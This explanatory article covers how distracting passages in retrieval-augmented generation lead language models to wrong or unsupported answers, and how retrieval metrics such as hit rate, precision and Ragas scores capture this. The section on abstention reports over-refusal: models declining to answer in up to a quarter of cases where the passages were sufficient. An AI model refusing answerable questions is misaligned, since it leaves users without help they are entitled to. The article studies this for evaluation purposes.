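# Irrelevant passages in retrieval-augmented generation: how they raise the risk of hallucination, and why retrieval precision matters as well as hit rate

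## How a retrieval system feeds a language model, and what can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a chosen collection of documents. A search program finds text that seems relevant to the question and puts it in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and RAG has since become the usual way to give a model material that was not in its training data, such as a company's contracts or this week's news.

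Without retrieved passages, a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that models invent answers when a question goes beyond that knowledge. Retrieval reduces this problem, but a search also returns text that resembles the question and does not contain the answer. Such text can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the right text is also in the prompt.

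### From documents to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, also called chunks, because whole documents are usually too long to search and read as units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and lets neighbouring passages overlap. OpenAI's search service, according to its *Retrieval* documentation, defaults to 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, so most of a document's text falls into two passages. Fixed cuts are quick and predictable, but they can end a passage in the middle of an idea.

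An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and fetches the passages whose vectors lie nearest. In the common design, the score of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the inner product of the two vectors:

*s*(*q*, *p*) = *E*<sub>Q</sub>(*q*) · *E*<sub>D</sub>(*p*)

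The functions *E*<sub>Q</sub> and *E*<sub>D</sub> embed questions and documents respectively. The system embeds the collection only once, which makes the search fast. For large collections, engineers add an approximate nearest-neighbour index, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, to avoid comparing the question with every passage. The drawback of embedding passages in advance is that the search never processes the question and passage together. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, since exact matching works better for identifiers, proper names and code.

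A reranker, a slower model that often reads the question and a candidate passage together, may then reorder the first few dozen candidates. According to Tang and colleagues, the first search is meant to miss nothing, and the reranker is meant to put the best candidates on top.

Finally, the system pastes the *k* highest-ranked passages, the top *k*, into the prompt next to the question. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 passages by default and up to 50 on request. Designers rarely set *k* to 1, because the passage with the answer may well rank third or seventh. If only one of the ten passages holds the answer, the system scores a hit, but its precision, the share of fetched passages that are relevant, is 10%, and the model reads nine passages that do not help. Developers can set a minimum score to keep weak matches out. According to *Assistants File Search*, OpenAI's documentation for an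 older tool scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, the default minimum was 0. OpenAI warned developers there that using less relevant content could lower the quality of answers.

In newer, "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a review of these systems, attributes the change to the weakness of the older pipeline, which searches once and cannot recover from a poor first result. But each search still produces a ranked list with irrelevant passages in it, and the review lists errors that compound from step to step among the risks.

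### Relevant, distracting and random passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, call a passage relevant if it contains all or part of the correct answer and gives useful context for the question. The gold passage is the one that a dataset's makers have labelled as the source of the answer. A random passage is drawn by chance from the collection and has no connection to the question. A distractor is related to the question but does not contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues give the example of a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son, Robert, for the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?"

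The two kinds of irrelevant passage are not sharply distinct. Amiraz and colleagues treat distraction as a matter of degree, and they measure a passage's distracting effect as the probability that a model answers when it sees only that passage and has the option to decline. Which passages count as irrelevant also depends on the test. They excluded as relevant any passage that contained the reference answer word for word, or from which a second model could infer it. A word-for-word test can err because a passage may contain the right name in an unrelated context.

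Distractors turn up in collections that nobody has tampered with, so they are a different problem from passages that an attacker plants to force a chosen answer. A separate line of studies covers planted passages, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reviews it.

### Why a similarity search brings up distractors

The score in the formula above measures how much a passage resembles the question. A question doesn't contain its own answer, so a passage that shares the question's names and subject can score well even if it doesn't supply the missing fact. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, a sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and a sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 28%. This order is right,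 but if the collection had no sentence with the date, the Armstrong sentence would rank first, and its score would not show that the date was missing.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrieval models on 250 questions, each paired with two texts, only one of which contained the answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one text repeated the game's title and said it had received mixed reviews. The other said that Ubisoft published the game, but placed that sentence between unrelated ones about a town in Nigeria. The models scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs, depending on the model.

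That test was deliberately a worst case, since the researchers combined several known weaknesses of retrieval models against the text with the answer. In a milder version, where the two texts differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the better models tended to score the text with the answer higher, though Contriever, which had trained without labelled question–passage pairs, did not. The presence of an answer therefore does affect retrieval scores, but brevity, a repeated name or an early position in the text can easily outweigh it.

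Another bias comes from the language models on which retrievers are built. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether retrievers give higher scores to text containing the answer that their underlying model favours. They wrote pairs of short sentences about the same subject. In the harder setting, one sentence stated the relation asked about but gave a less expected answer, while the other contained the expected answer but stated a different relation. Across eight retrievers, including two Qwen3-Embedding models from 2025, the more strongly the underlying model favoured an answer, the more the retrieval score shifted towards the sentence containing it. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 in this setting, and from 0.21 to 0.52 when both sentences stated the right relation. These correlations are modest and come from template sentences,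 and the study used only cases where the model already favoured the expected answer. Even so, they show one way in which a passage about the wrong relation can rank higher.

Reranking does not remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia with a standard embedding model and reranked the first 20 results. The irrelevant passages in the top five had a higher average distracting effect after reranking than before. Their explanation is that a passage wrongly ranked highly by both the retriever and the reranker is also likely to mislead the model that writes the answer.

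### One question with two different companions

Amiraz and colleagues give an example in which a single passage changes the answer. The question is "What movie has the song on the road again?" and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The prompt contains the right passage, which describes how the film's executive producer approached the country singer Willie Nelson about a song for the soundtrack.

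A second passage, titled "Classic Songs in Films", came after it. According to this text, many people wrongly believe that the song first appeared in the 1980 film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It suggests that the film's scenes of truck driving and life on the road led to this belief. Falcon-3-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

The researchers then replaced the second passage with a milder one, "Willie Nelson Hits", about two other Nelson songs and the films that used them, *The Soldier* and *Brokeback Mountain*. The model now answered "Honeysuckle Rose". Both versions of the second passage were about Nelson and mentioned films. The important difference seems to be that only the original put a film next to the song in the question, and the surrounding denials did not cancel the link.

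Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote both companion passages for the test, so neither came from a search engine. It was told to give a wrong answer with a disclaimer in the first. Falcon-3-3B is also easily misled, since it often ignores instructions to abstain. When Amiraz and colleagues showed seven models the misleading passage alone, the probability of answering was at least 0.97 for the three smallest, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the three with seven or eight billion parameters, and 0.04 for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B.

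A second case from the same study is closer to ordinary use because a retriever and reranker fetched the distractor. The question was when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the prompt included the correct passage, which gives April 2005. The distractor, from an article on the same series, described a later English dub that reached the channel on 29 September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date. When shown only the distractor, all seven models, including the largest, answered with a probability of 1.0. A passage can have this effect without containing anything false, because it is about the right series and channel and includes a date.

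### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

Writers use "hallucination" loosely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which covers only whether a statement is true. A RAG system is also supposed to answer from its documents, so it can fail by giving a true answer that the documents don't support.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) distinguish factual hallucinations, which are wrong answers, from grounding violations, which are answers without support in the system's documents, whether or not they are correct. They argue that most grounding violations come from parametric leakage, in which the model answers from its training. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three commercial systems they tested, but their definitions do not depend on the test results.

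Their test shows that an answer can be correct without being supported by the documents. It included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, each asked three times. The system built on Google's Gemini answered 53 of the 54 times, and 33 of those answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy score would credit all 33, even though each is a grounding violation. The reverse also occurs. Setiawan took passages that held the answer and replaced the right name with a wrong one, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn. A model that repeats the planted name gives a false answer that its documents fully support.

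The *Smokey and the Bandit II* answer is false, and neither passage supports it. The *One Piece* answer is also false but harder to catch, because a user who followed a citation to the passage would find the date there, given for a different dub. Studies differ in whether they count false answers or unsupported ones as hallucinations, so their rates are comparable only where the definitions match.

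### Correct, abstained, wrong

A model that finds no answer in its passages can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, counts abstentions and wrong answers alike, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether hallucination has increased. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, abstains on 10 and gets 10 wrong, and that adding distractors to the prompt lowers accuracy to 70%. Abstentions may have risen to 20, which would mean the model hallucinates no more than before, or wrong answers may have risen to 20, which would mean hallucination has doubled.

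Real results contain such pairs. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave correct descriptions equally often, but Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often because it hardly ever abstained. Do Rosario and colleagues found the opposite pattern among commercial RAG systems: accuracy differed by ten points while the shares of wrong answers were nearly equal. (In the table, the abstentions of the first two models and the wrong answers of the three RAG systems follow by subtraction.)

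| Test | System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KGHaluBench*, no retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| *KGHaluBench*, no retrieval | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, RAG | Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, RAG | OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, RAG | CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% |

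When distractors lower accuracy, the lost points can also reflect refusals as well as wrong answers. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o models text from their retrieval test that lacked the answer, accuracy fell slightly below its level with no document at all, because the models sometimes replied, sensibly, that the document did not provide the information. The Decoder, a news site, reported that in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models on long and distracting inputs, Claude models were more likely to refuse, while GPT models more often gave plausible wrong answers.

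Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring by accuracy alone also rewards unwarranted guessing, since a guess may earn a point and an abstention never does. To discourage this, Do Rosario and colleagues penalize errors. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points (this *k* is unrelated to the *k* of top *k*). If a system is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). With their choice of *k* = 4, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 80% likely to be right. With *k* = 0, which is plain accuracy, a guess never lowers the score. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does to the user, so the separate rates of correct answers,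 wrong answers and abstentions are more informative than any single score built from them.

Models can also abstain when they should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use the passages they receive, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 25.9% of cases where the passages were sufficient, Llama-3.1-8B in 21.3% and Qwen3-235B in 12.0%. Setiawan therefore measures both how often a model answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains on questions it has already answered correctly from good passages. Irrelevant passages can worsen both. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that such passages made models overconfident, and that models could also refuse questions whose answers they had learned in training.

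## What hit rate and precision measure

A wrong answer from a RAG system can be the fault of the search or of the model that read the results. To tell these apart, engineers score the ranked list of passages separately from the answer. Most of the scores come from information retrieval, the older study of search engines, where a person read down the page of results.

### Scoring one ranked list

For one question, let *R* be the number of relevant passages in the whole collection, and let *r*<sub>k</sub> be the number of them in the top *k*.

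- Hit at *k* = 1 if *r*<sub>k</sub> ≥ 1, otherwise 0
- Precision at *k* = *r*<sub>k</sub> / *k*
- Recall at *k* = *r*<sub>k</sub> / *R*

A system's score is the average over all test questions, and the average of the hits is the hit rate.

In an invented example, an employee asks a company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave the company grants. Three passages in the collection give the number, one each in the staff handbook, a list of common questions and a contract template. The search returns five passages but misses the one in the template. Each row of the table gives the scores for the search results up to that rank.

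| Rank | Passage | Relevant | Hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules on sick leave | no | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Staff handbook on parental leave | yes | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | How to apply for parental leave (eight weeks' notice) | no | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | Common questions about leave | yes | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | Canteen opening hours | no | 1 | 40% | 67% |

Precision rises and falls along the ranked list. An irrelevant next result lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while a relevant one raises both, according to *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook section from Stanford.

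Two other common scores depend on rank. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, a pair of medical test sets, defines mean reciprocal rank (MRR) as the average over questions of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first relevant passage. The example list scores 1/2. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes in all the relevant passages and allows for degrees of relevance. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the grade that an assessor gave the passage at rank *i*, then:

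DCG at *k* = Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> (2<sup>*g*<sub>i</sub></sup> − 1) / log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *i*)

nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible ranking. With relevant passages graded 1 and the rest 0, the example list scores 0.63 for rank 2 and 0.43 for rank 4, a total of 1.06. A perfect list would have the three relevant passages at the top and score 2.13, so nDCG is 0.50.

Now suppose the search returns ten passages instead of five, and the extra five are all irrelevant. Hit, recall, MRR and nDCG stay the same, but precision falls from 40% to 20%. A team that tracks only the first four scores would not notice that the model reads eight irrelevant passages instead of three.

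Precision is still a crude measure of the danger, because it counts all irrelevant passages alike. The canteen's opening hours are unlikely to mislead a model about parental leave, but it could easily mistake the eight weeks' notice for the length of the leave. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) defines an optional score, Harm@K, as the share of the top *k* passages graded 1 or 2 out of 5. Harm@K has the same limit as precision. UDCG, a newer score, subtracts points for distractors.

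### Why precision falls as hit rate rises

For a fixed ranking, hit rate cannot fall as *k* grows, because a question with a hit in the top 3 also has one in the top 10. But once *k* exceeds the number of relevant passages, *R*, precision can be at most *R*/*k*. With one relevant passage, that limit is 20% at *k* = 5 and 10% at *k* = 10, however good the search is. Stanford gives an example with eight relevant documents and 20 results, where even a perfect system reaches a precision of only 0.4.

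Because of this ceiling, precision averaged over questions depends on both the quality of the search and the number of relevant passages each question has. Partly for this reason, the textbook calls precision at *k* the least stable of the common measures. It describes an alternative, R-precision, which is the precision of the top *R* results, where *R* is the number of relevant passages for that question. The parental-leave question has *R* = 3 and one relevant passage in the top 3, so its R-precision is 33%.

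If every question in a test set has exactly one relevant passage, precision at *k*, averaged over the questions, equals the hit rate divided by *k*. Two retrievers compared at the same *k* will then rank the same on both scores, so precision adds no information. It becomes informative when questions have several relevant passages, when *k* changes, or when the system returns fewer passages for some questions than for others.

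Real hit rates also rise more slowly as *k* increases. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 500 questions through a small system. The hit rate was 72.6% at *k* = 2, 77.8% at *k* = 3, 80.7% at *k* = 4 and 83.4% at *k* = 5, while answer quality peaked at *k* = 3.

### Two scores called "context precision"

RAG evaluation tools often report a "context precision", but they do not all compute the same thing. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses plain precision, which is the number of relevant passages divided by *k*.

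Ragas, a widely used open-source tool, weights precision by rank. According to its *Context Precision* documentation, it calculates the precision at each rank that holds a relevant passage and averages these values over the relevant passages retrieved. For the parental-leave list this gives (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50, compared with a plain precision of 0.40. Adding five irrelevant passages to the end of the list lowers plain precision to 0.20 but leaves the Ragas score at 0.50. The documentation's example uses a relevant sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and an irrelevant one about the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1 when the relevant sentence is alone or comes first, and 0.5 when it comes second.

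A relevant passage followed by nine distractors gets a perfect Ragas score even though precision is only 10%. The score is a reasonable measure of ranking, but it doesn't measure how much irrelevant text the model has to read, and it doesn't fall when the search misses relevant passages. The textbook's average precision divides by the number of relevant passages in the collection, so it would give the example list 0.33. Ragas also offers plain precision for teams that label passages by identifier.

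*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, defined a different measure called "context relevance". A language model picks out the sentences that are crucial to the question, and the score is their share of all sentences retrieved. This comes closer to measuring the amount of irrelevant text, since it also counts useless sentences inside a relevant passage. It was the hardest of the paper's three measures to automate. On a test built from 50 Wikipedia pages, it agreed with human judges in 70% of comparisons, against 95% for the measure of whether an answer follows from its passages. ChatGPT often failed to pick the crucial sentences, especially from longer texts.

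### An error budget

None of these scores counts wrong answers. To connect them with hallucination, divide the test questions into those with at least one relevant passage in the prompt and those with none. The hit rate *h* is the share with a relevant passage. Let *w*<sub>hit</sub> be the rate of wrong answers among these questions, and *w*<sub>miss</sub> the rate among the rest. Then:

Wrong answers = *h* × *w*<sub>hit</sub> + (1 − *h*) × *w*<sub>miss</sub>

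This formula holds for any system because it only adds up two groups. It doesn't include precision, but irrelevant passages can raise the two *w* terms if the extra text misleads the model. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Setting | *h* | *w*<sub>hit</sub> | *w*<sub>miss</sub> | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.0% + 8.0% = 12.0% |
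| *k* = 10 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 10.8% + 5.0% = 15.8% |
| *k* = 10, if the model were not misled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.5% + 4.0% = 8.5% |

Going from 3 to 10 passages halves the number of misses but increases wrong answers by almost a third. At *k* = 3, two thirds of the wrong answers come from questions where the search found nothing relevant, whereas at *k* = 10, two thirds come from questions where the right passage was in the prompt. A better search wouldn't help much with those questions unless it also removed the misleading passages.

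A larger *k* reduces wrong answers only under this condition, where Δ marks the change from the smaller *k* to the larger one and *h*′ is the hit rate at the larger *k*:

Δ*h* × (*w*<sub>miss</sub> − *w*<sub>hit</sub>) > *h*′ × Δ*w*<sub>hit</sub> + (1 − *h*′) × Δ*w*<sub>miss</sub>

The left side is the share of errors avoided because some questions now have a relevant passage, with both *w* terms taken at the smaller *k*. The right side is the share added because the model now reads more irrelevant text. In the example, the left side is 0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5 points and the right side is 6.3 + 1.0 = 7.3 points. The larger *k* would have broken even if *w*<sub>hit</sub> had risen only from 5% to 7.8%. This margin is small because the damage on the right applies to nine questions in ten, while only one in ten gains a relevant passage. It shrinks further as *k* increases and the hit rate levels off.

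The share of correct answers can be calculated in the same way, and it can rise along with the share of wrong ones. Suppose that at *k* = 3 the invented system answers correctly in 85% of hits and, from parametric knowledge, in 10% of misses, and that at *k* = 10 these rates are 82% and 12%. Correct answers then rise from 70% to 75%, wrong answers rise from 12% to 15.8%, and abstentions fall from 18% to 9.2%. The deeper search is more accurate, but its average score is lower, 0.12 instead of 0.22, under the scoring rule of do Rosario and colleagues, which takes off four points for a wrong answer.

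A rise in *w*<sub>hit</sub> does not by itself prove distraction, because the set of questions with a hit has also changed. The questions that first get a hit between ranks 4 and 10 are those whose relevant passage was hard to find, and they may also be harder to answer. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to compare the same questions at both depths, or separate the change in the mix of questions from the change in the rates. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) make this separation for refusals in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, using a statistical method from 1955.

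Other papers divide up errors in similar ways. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) writes the chance of a correct answer through retrieval as *P*<sub>ret</sub> × *P*<sub>gen</sub>, the chance of finding the right passages times the chance of answering correctly from them. This is the hit term of the sum for correct answers, and it leaves out the answers a model gets right after a miss. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) sorts errors into retrieval failures, reasoning failures and hallucinations. Language models accounted for a larger share of the errors with one embedding model, Kanon 2 Embedder, probably because it sharply reduced retrieval failures. A larger share of such errors does not mean that the language model got worse.

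### Accuracy given a hit

The share of correct answers among questions with a hit, often written Acc|Hit, is meant to show how well the model answers when the search succeeds. In the notation above, it equals 1 minus *w*<sub>hit</sub> minus the abstention rate for those questions.

Dallaire defines hit rate more strictly and counts a hit only if the top *k* contains all the gold evidence, meaning every passage graded 4 or 5. The study's test used 50 questions that users had asked a system over scientific papers. The median question had ten such passages, so at least half of the questions could not have had a hit at *k* = 5. The strict and ordinary definitions give the same result for questions with a single relevant passage, but their results can't be compared for other questions. Dallaire tracked the strict measure but didn't report it, so the study gives no figures for its premise that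 strong models answer well once they have all the evidence.

Even on the ordinary definition, accuracy given a hit depends on the retrieved passages as well as the model. In the invented example, it fell from 85% to 82% with the same model because more passages were retrieved alongside the relevant one. The figure means little without the *k* used to measure it.

### Questions that need several passages

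Many questions require more than one relevant passage. To say which of two drugs regulators approved first, a model needs both approval dates. Suppose each date appears in the top *k* passages for 80% of such questions, independently of the other. The hit rate is then 96%, because either date counts as a hit, but the prompt contains both dates for only 64% of questions. For the other 32% that count as hits, the model has only one date, and it may be more likely to guess than if it had neither.

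Ru and colleagues break the reference answer into separate claims and measure "claim recall", the share of these claims that the retrieved passages support. In their tests, which covered ten subject areas and used long answers, claim recall was 74.0% for the keyword search BM25 and 83.5% for the embedding model E5-Mistral. Precision was 52.3% and 61.8%, respectively. These precision figures are high compared with a ceiling of 20%, largely because a passage counts as relevant if it supports any one claim of a long answer.

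Precision can also rise without the model getting much new information. When Ru and colleagues increased the overlap between neighbouring passages, precision rose from 69.3% to 71.1% but claim recall only from 77.8% to 78.1%, because the search was returning more passages with similar content.

They count a wrong claim as a hallucination only if no retrieved passage supports it. If a retrieved passage does support it, they call the fault "noise sensitivity". A mistake copied from a distractor therefore raises a system's noise sensitivity, where lower is better, but does not count as a hallucination. When they raised *k* from 5 to 20, claim recall rose by 16 points and noise sensitivity by 1.4, a much better trade-off than in the invented example.

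### Who decides what is relevant

All these scores depend on where an assessor draws the line between relevant and irrelevant passages. Ren graded passages from 0 to 6. In one example, four passages were on the topic of a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid. One gave the exact substitute tablets and scored 6, a section on dosing padded with storage advice scored 4, a note on encouraging patients to take the tablets scored 2, and a remark on cost scored 0. If being on topic is enough, precision among these four is 100%. At a threshold of 3 it is 50%, and at a threshold of 5 it is 25%. The three lower-scoring passages resemble the question without fully answering it, and distractors are found among passages like these.

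Nobody can label every question-passage pair in a collection as large as Ren's, which has 63,650 passages and 3,185 questions, or about 203 million pairs. The usual solution is pooling, in which an assessor judges the top results from several retrievers and every other passage counts as irrelevant. Ren's first pool took the top ten passages from each of three retrievers. A wider pool for 100 of the questions showed that the first had caught only about half of the relevant passages then known. The published version takes the top 20 from each of six retrievers and has 230,964 labels, all from a language model and not reviewed at scale by midwives.

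Missing labels distort the scores to different degrees. Precision comes out too low when a retriever finds a relevant passage that nobody judged. Recall is distorted most, because its denominator is the total number of relevant passages, which pooling undercounts. Ren regards hit rate and MRR as robust, since one labelled passage is enough for a hit.

That assumption is fair for Ren's data, which has more than 70 judged passages per question, but it fails where labels are sparse. Kochergin and Konovalov tested four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 questions from conversations. By the labels, the top five passages included a gold passage for 28% of questions with the weakest retriever and 82% with the strongest. The researchers then had a language model, phi-4, judge whether the passages supported the reference answer. Among the questions counted as misses, the passages supported the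 answer for 28% with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. By content, the top five held at least part of the answer for 55% of all questions with the weakest retriever and 95% with the strongest. Relying on the labels therefore undercounted hits for both retrievers and overstated the gap between them.

Kochergin and Konovalov checked in several ways whether the judge had been too generous. A blind audit by a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, also found that the share of apparent misses that were real fell as the retrievers improved, though less steeply. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 62% to 67% of questions correctly when given hidden hits, 23% to 30% when given real misses, and 1% when given no passages. The effect was smaller on a second dataset, where people had chosen the gold passages, but still large enough to matter. There, the share of apparent misses that held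 the answer was 23% for the weakest retriever and about 40% for the strongest two.

They found that, for one of the stronger retrievers, 41% of the hidden hits depended on a passage that the dataset's makers had picked as a distractor for that same question. For a question about why glucose meters respond only to glucose, for example, the retriever found a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to D-glucose. This passage was labeled irrelevant, although the gold document contained it word for word. An experiment that takes its distractors from such labels will include some passages that hold the answer, so it will tend to underestimate the harm that real distractors do.

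Recall has a further problem in live systems, where documents come and go and nobody knows *R*. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, describe three ways round it. A team can label a fixed set of questions and documents and redo the work when the collection changes. It can estimate *R*, for example by pooling or by comparing what two different searches find. Or it can use a score without *R*, such as the authors' own *T*, which rewards each relevant passage in the top *k* and subtracts for the share of irrelevant ones:

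*T* = (1 − α) × *r*<sub>k</sub> − α × (*k* − *r*<sub>k</sub>) / *k*

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily irrelevant passages count. With α = 0.5, the parental-leave list scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. A team still has to judge the *k* passages that the search returned, but not the rest of the collection.

Missing labels also distort how the error budget is split between hits and misses, though not its total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 of 100 questions truly have a relevant passage in the prompt, and that the model gives wrong answers to 10% of these and to half of the other ten. That makes 14 wrong answers. If the labels overlook 15 of the 90 hits, the measured hit rate is 75%, and the 25 apparent misses include 15 questions that do have a relevant passage. The measured *w*<sub>miss</sub> is then 26% instead of 50%. This makes the search look worse than it is and greatly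 overstates how well the model answers without evidence.

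## Experiments in which the retrieved passages lack the answer

In the error budget, *w*<sub>miss</sub> is the rate of wrong answers when the search finds no relevant passage. Researchers estimate it by giving a model only passages that lack the answer and counting how often it answers anyway. A system meant to answer from its documents should abstain every time.

A model may know the answer from training even when the retrieved passages lack it, so the share of questions it answers is only an upper limit on *w*<sub>miss</sub>. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a passage misled the model, since it might have guessed wrongly with no passage at all.

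### The distracting effect of one passage

The simplest version of the experiment puts a single irrelevant passage in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues told the model to answer from the documents, not to use its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the documents did not contain the answer. They define the distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* as:

DE<sub>*q*</sub>(*p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

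The researchers use the probability that the model gives to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" as a score between 0 and 1. This takes one pass through the prompt, without generating any text.

The score means little if the passage contains the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues applied the two checks described earlier, for the answer's exact words and for text that implies it, instead of relying on labels.

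Some of their passages came from a search of Wikipedia, with and without a reranker. To find a wider range, they also built a retriever that looks for text close to the question but far from its answer. It subtracts a multiple of the answer's vector from the question's, *E*<sub>Q</sub>(*q*) − λ*E*<sub>D</sub>(*a*), where a larger λ moves the search further from the answer. At λ = 0.5 it found almost the same passages as the ordinary search, and at λ = 2 it returned passages that were off the subject, so they used λ = 1.

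Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the remaining passages, which were of four kinds:

- Related topic: a passage on a closely related subject, without the answer.
- Hypothetical: a passage that describes a situation in which the answer would be different, such as anniversary customs in ancient Rome for a question about modern anniversary gifts.
- Negation: a passage that mentions a wrong answer and denies it.
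- Modal statement: a passage that gives a wrong answer and adds that it is uncertain. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage was of this kind.

Most of the scores were near the ends of the scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% were below 0.2 or above 0.8, as were about 90% for the Qwen models. A typical passage therefore leads a model to answer either almost never or almost every time, and a middling average mostly reflects a mixture of these two kinds of passage. The top irrelevant results from ordinary search, especially after reranking, were among the most distracting passages. Related-topic passages were among the least distracting, and modal statements were the most distracting of the machine-written kinds. But for about 48% of the questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than search with reranking.

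The seven models largely agreed on which passages were distracting, with very high rank correlations between them, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is mostly a property of the passage. But models can rank passages in the same order and still differ widely in how often they answer. For a question about when a car first had an airbag, the search found a passage about airbag patents from the early 1950s. The distracting effect was 0.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which answered with the date of a patent application.

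Amiraz and colleagues considered comparing a model's answers with and without the passage, but decided against it, partly because their score requires no assumptions about what the model already knows. They use the score only to rank passages for the same question, and the choice is sound for that purpose because a model's general tendency to answer would affect all the passages alike. But a score of 0.9 does not show that the passage caused the answer. A model that ignores the instruction to abstain, as Falcon-3-3B often did, will produce high scores for almost any passage, and some of its answers may be right.

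### Sufficient context

Real prompts usually contain several passages, which need to be judged together. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. A context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

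Sufficient context differs from a hit in two ways. First, a search can score a hit without returning sufficient context, as when a question needs two approval dates and the search finds only one. Second, the definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a context that supports a wrong answer counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues defined it this way because a live system has no answer key and must judge from the question and the passages alone.

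Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, then used to judge whether each context met it. On 115 deliberately difficult cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the context contained the reference answer. It rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, a set about current facts that comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only 44.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

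The hand-labelled cases give the most direct estimate of *w*<sub>miss</sub>. Of the 115 cases, 52 had insufficient context, and the table shows how five models responded to them. The last column gives the error rate on the other 63.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong when context was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
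| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

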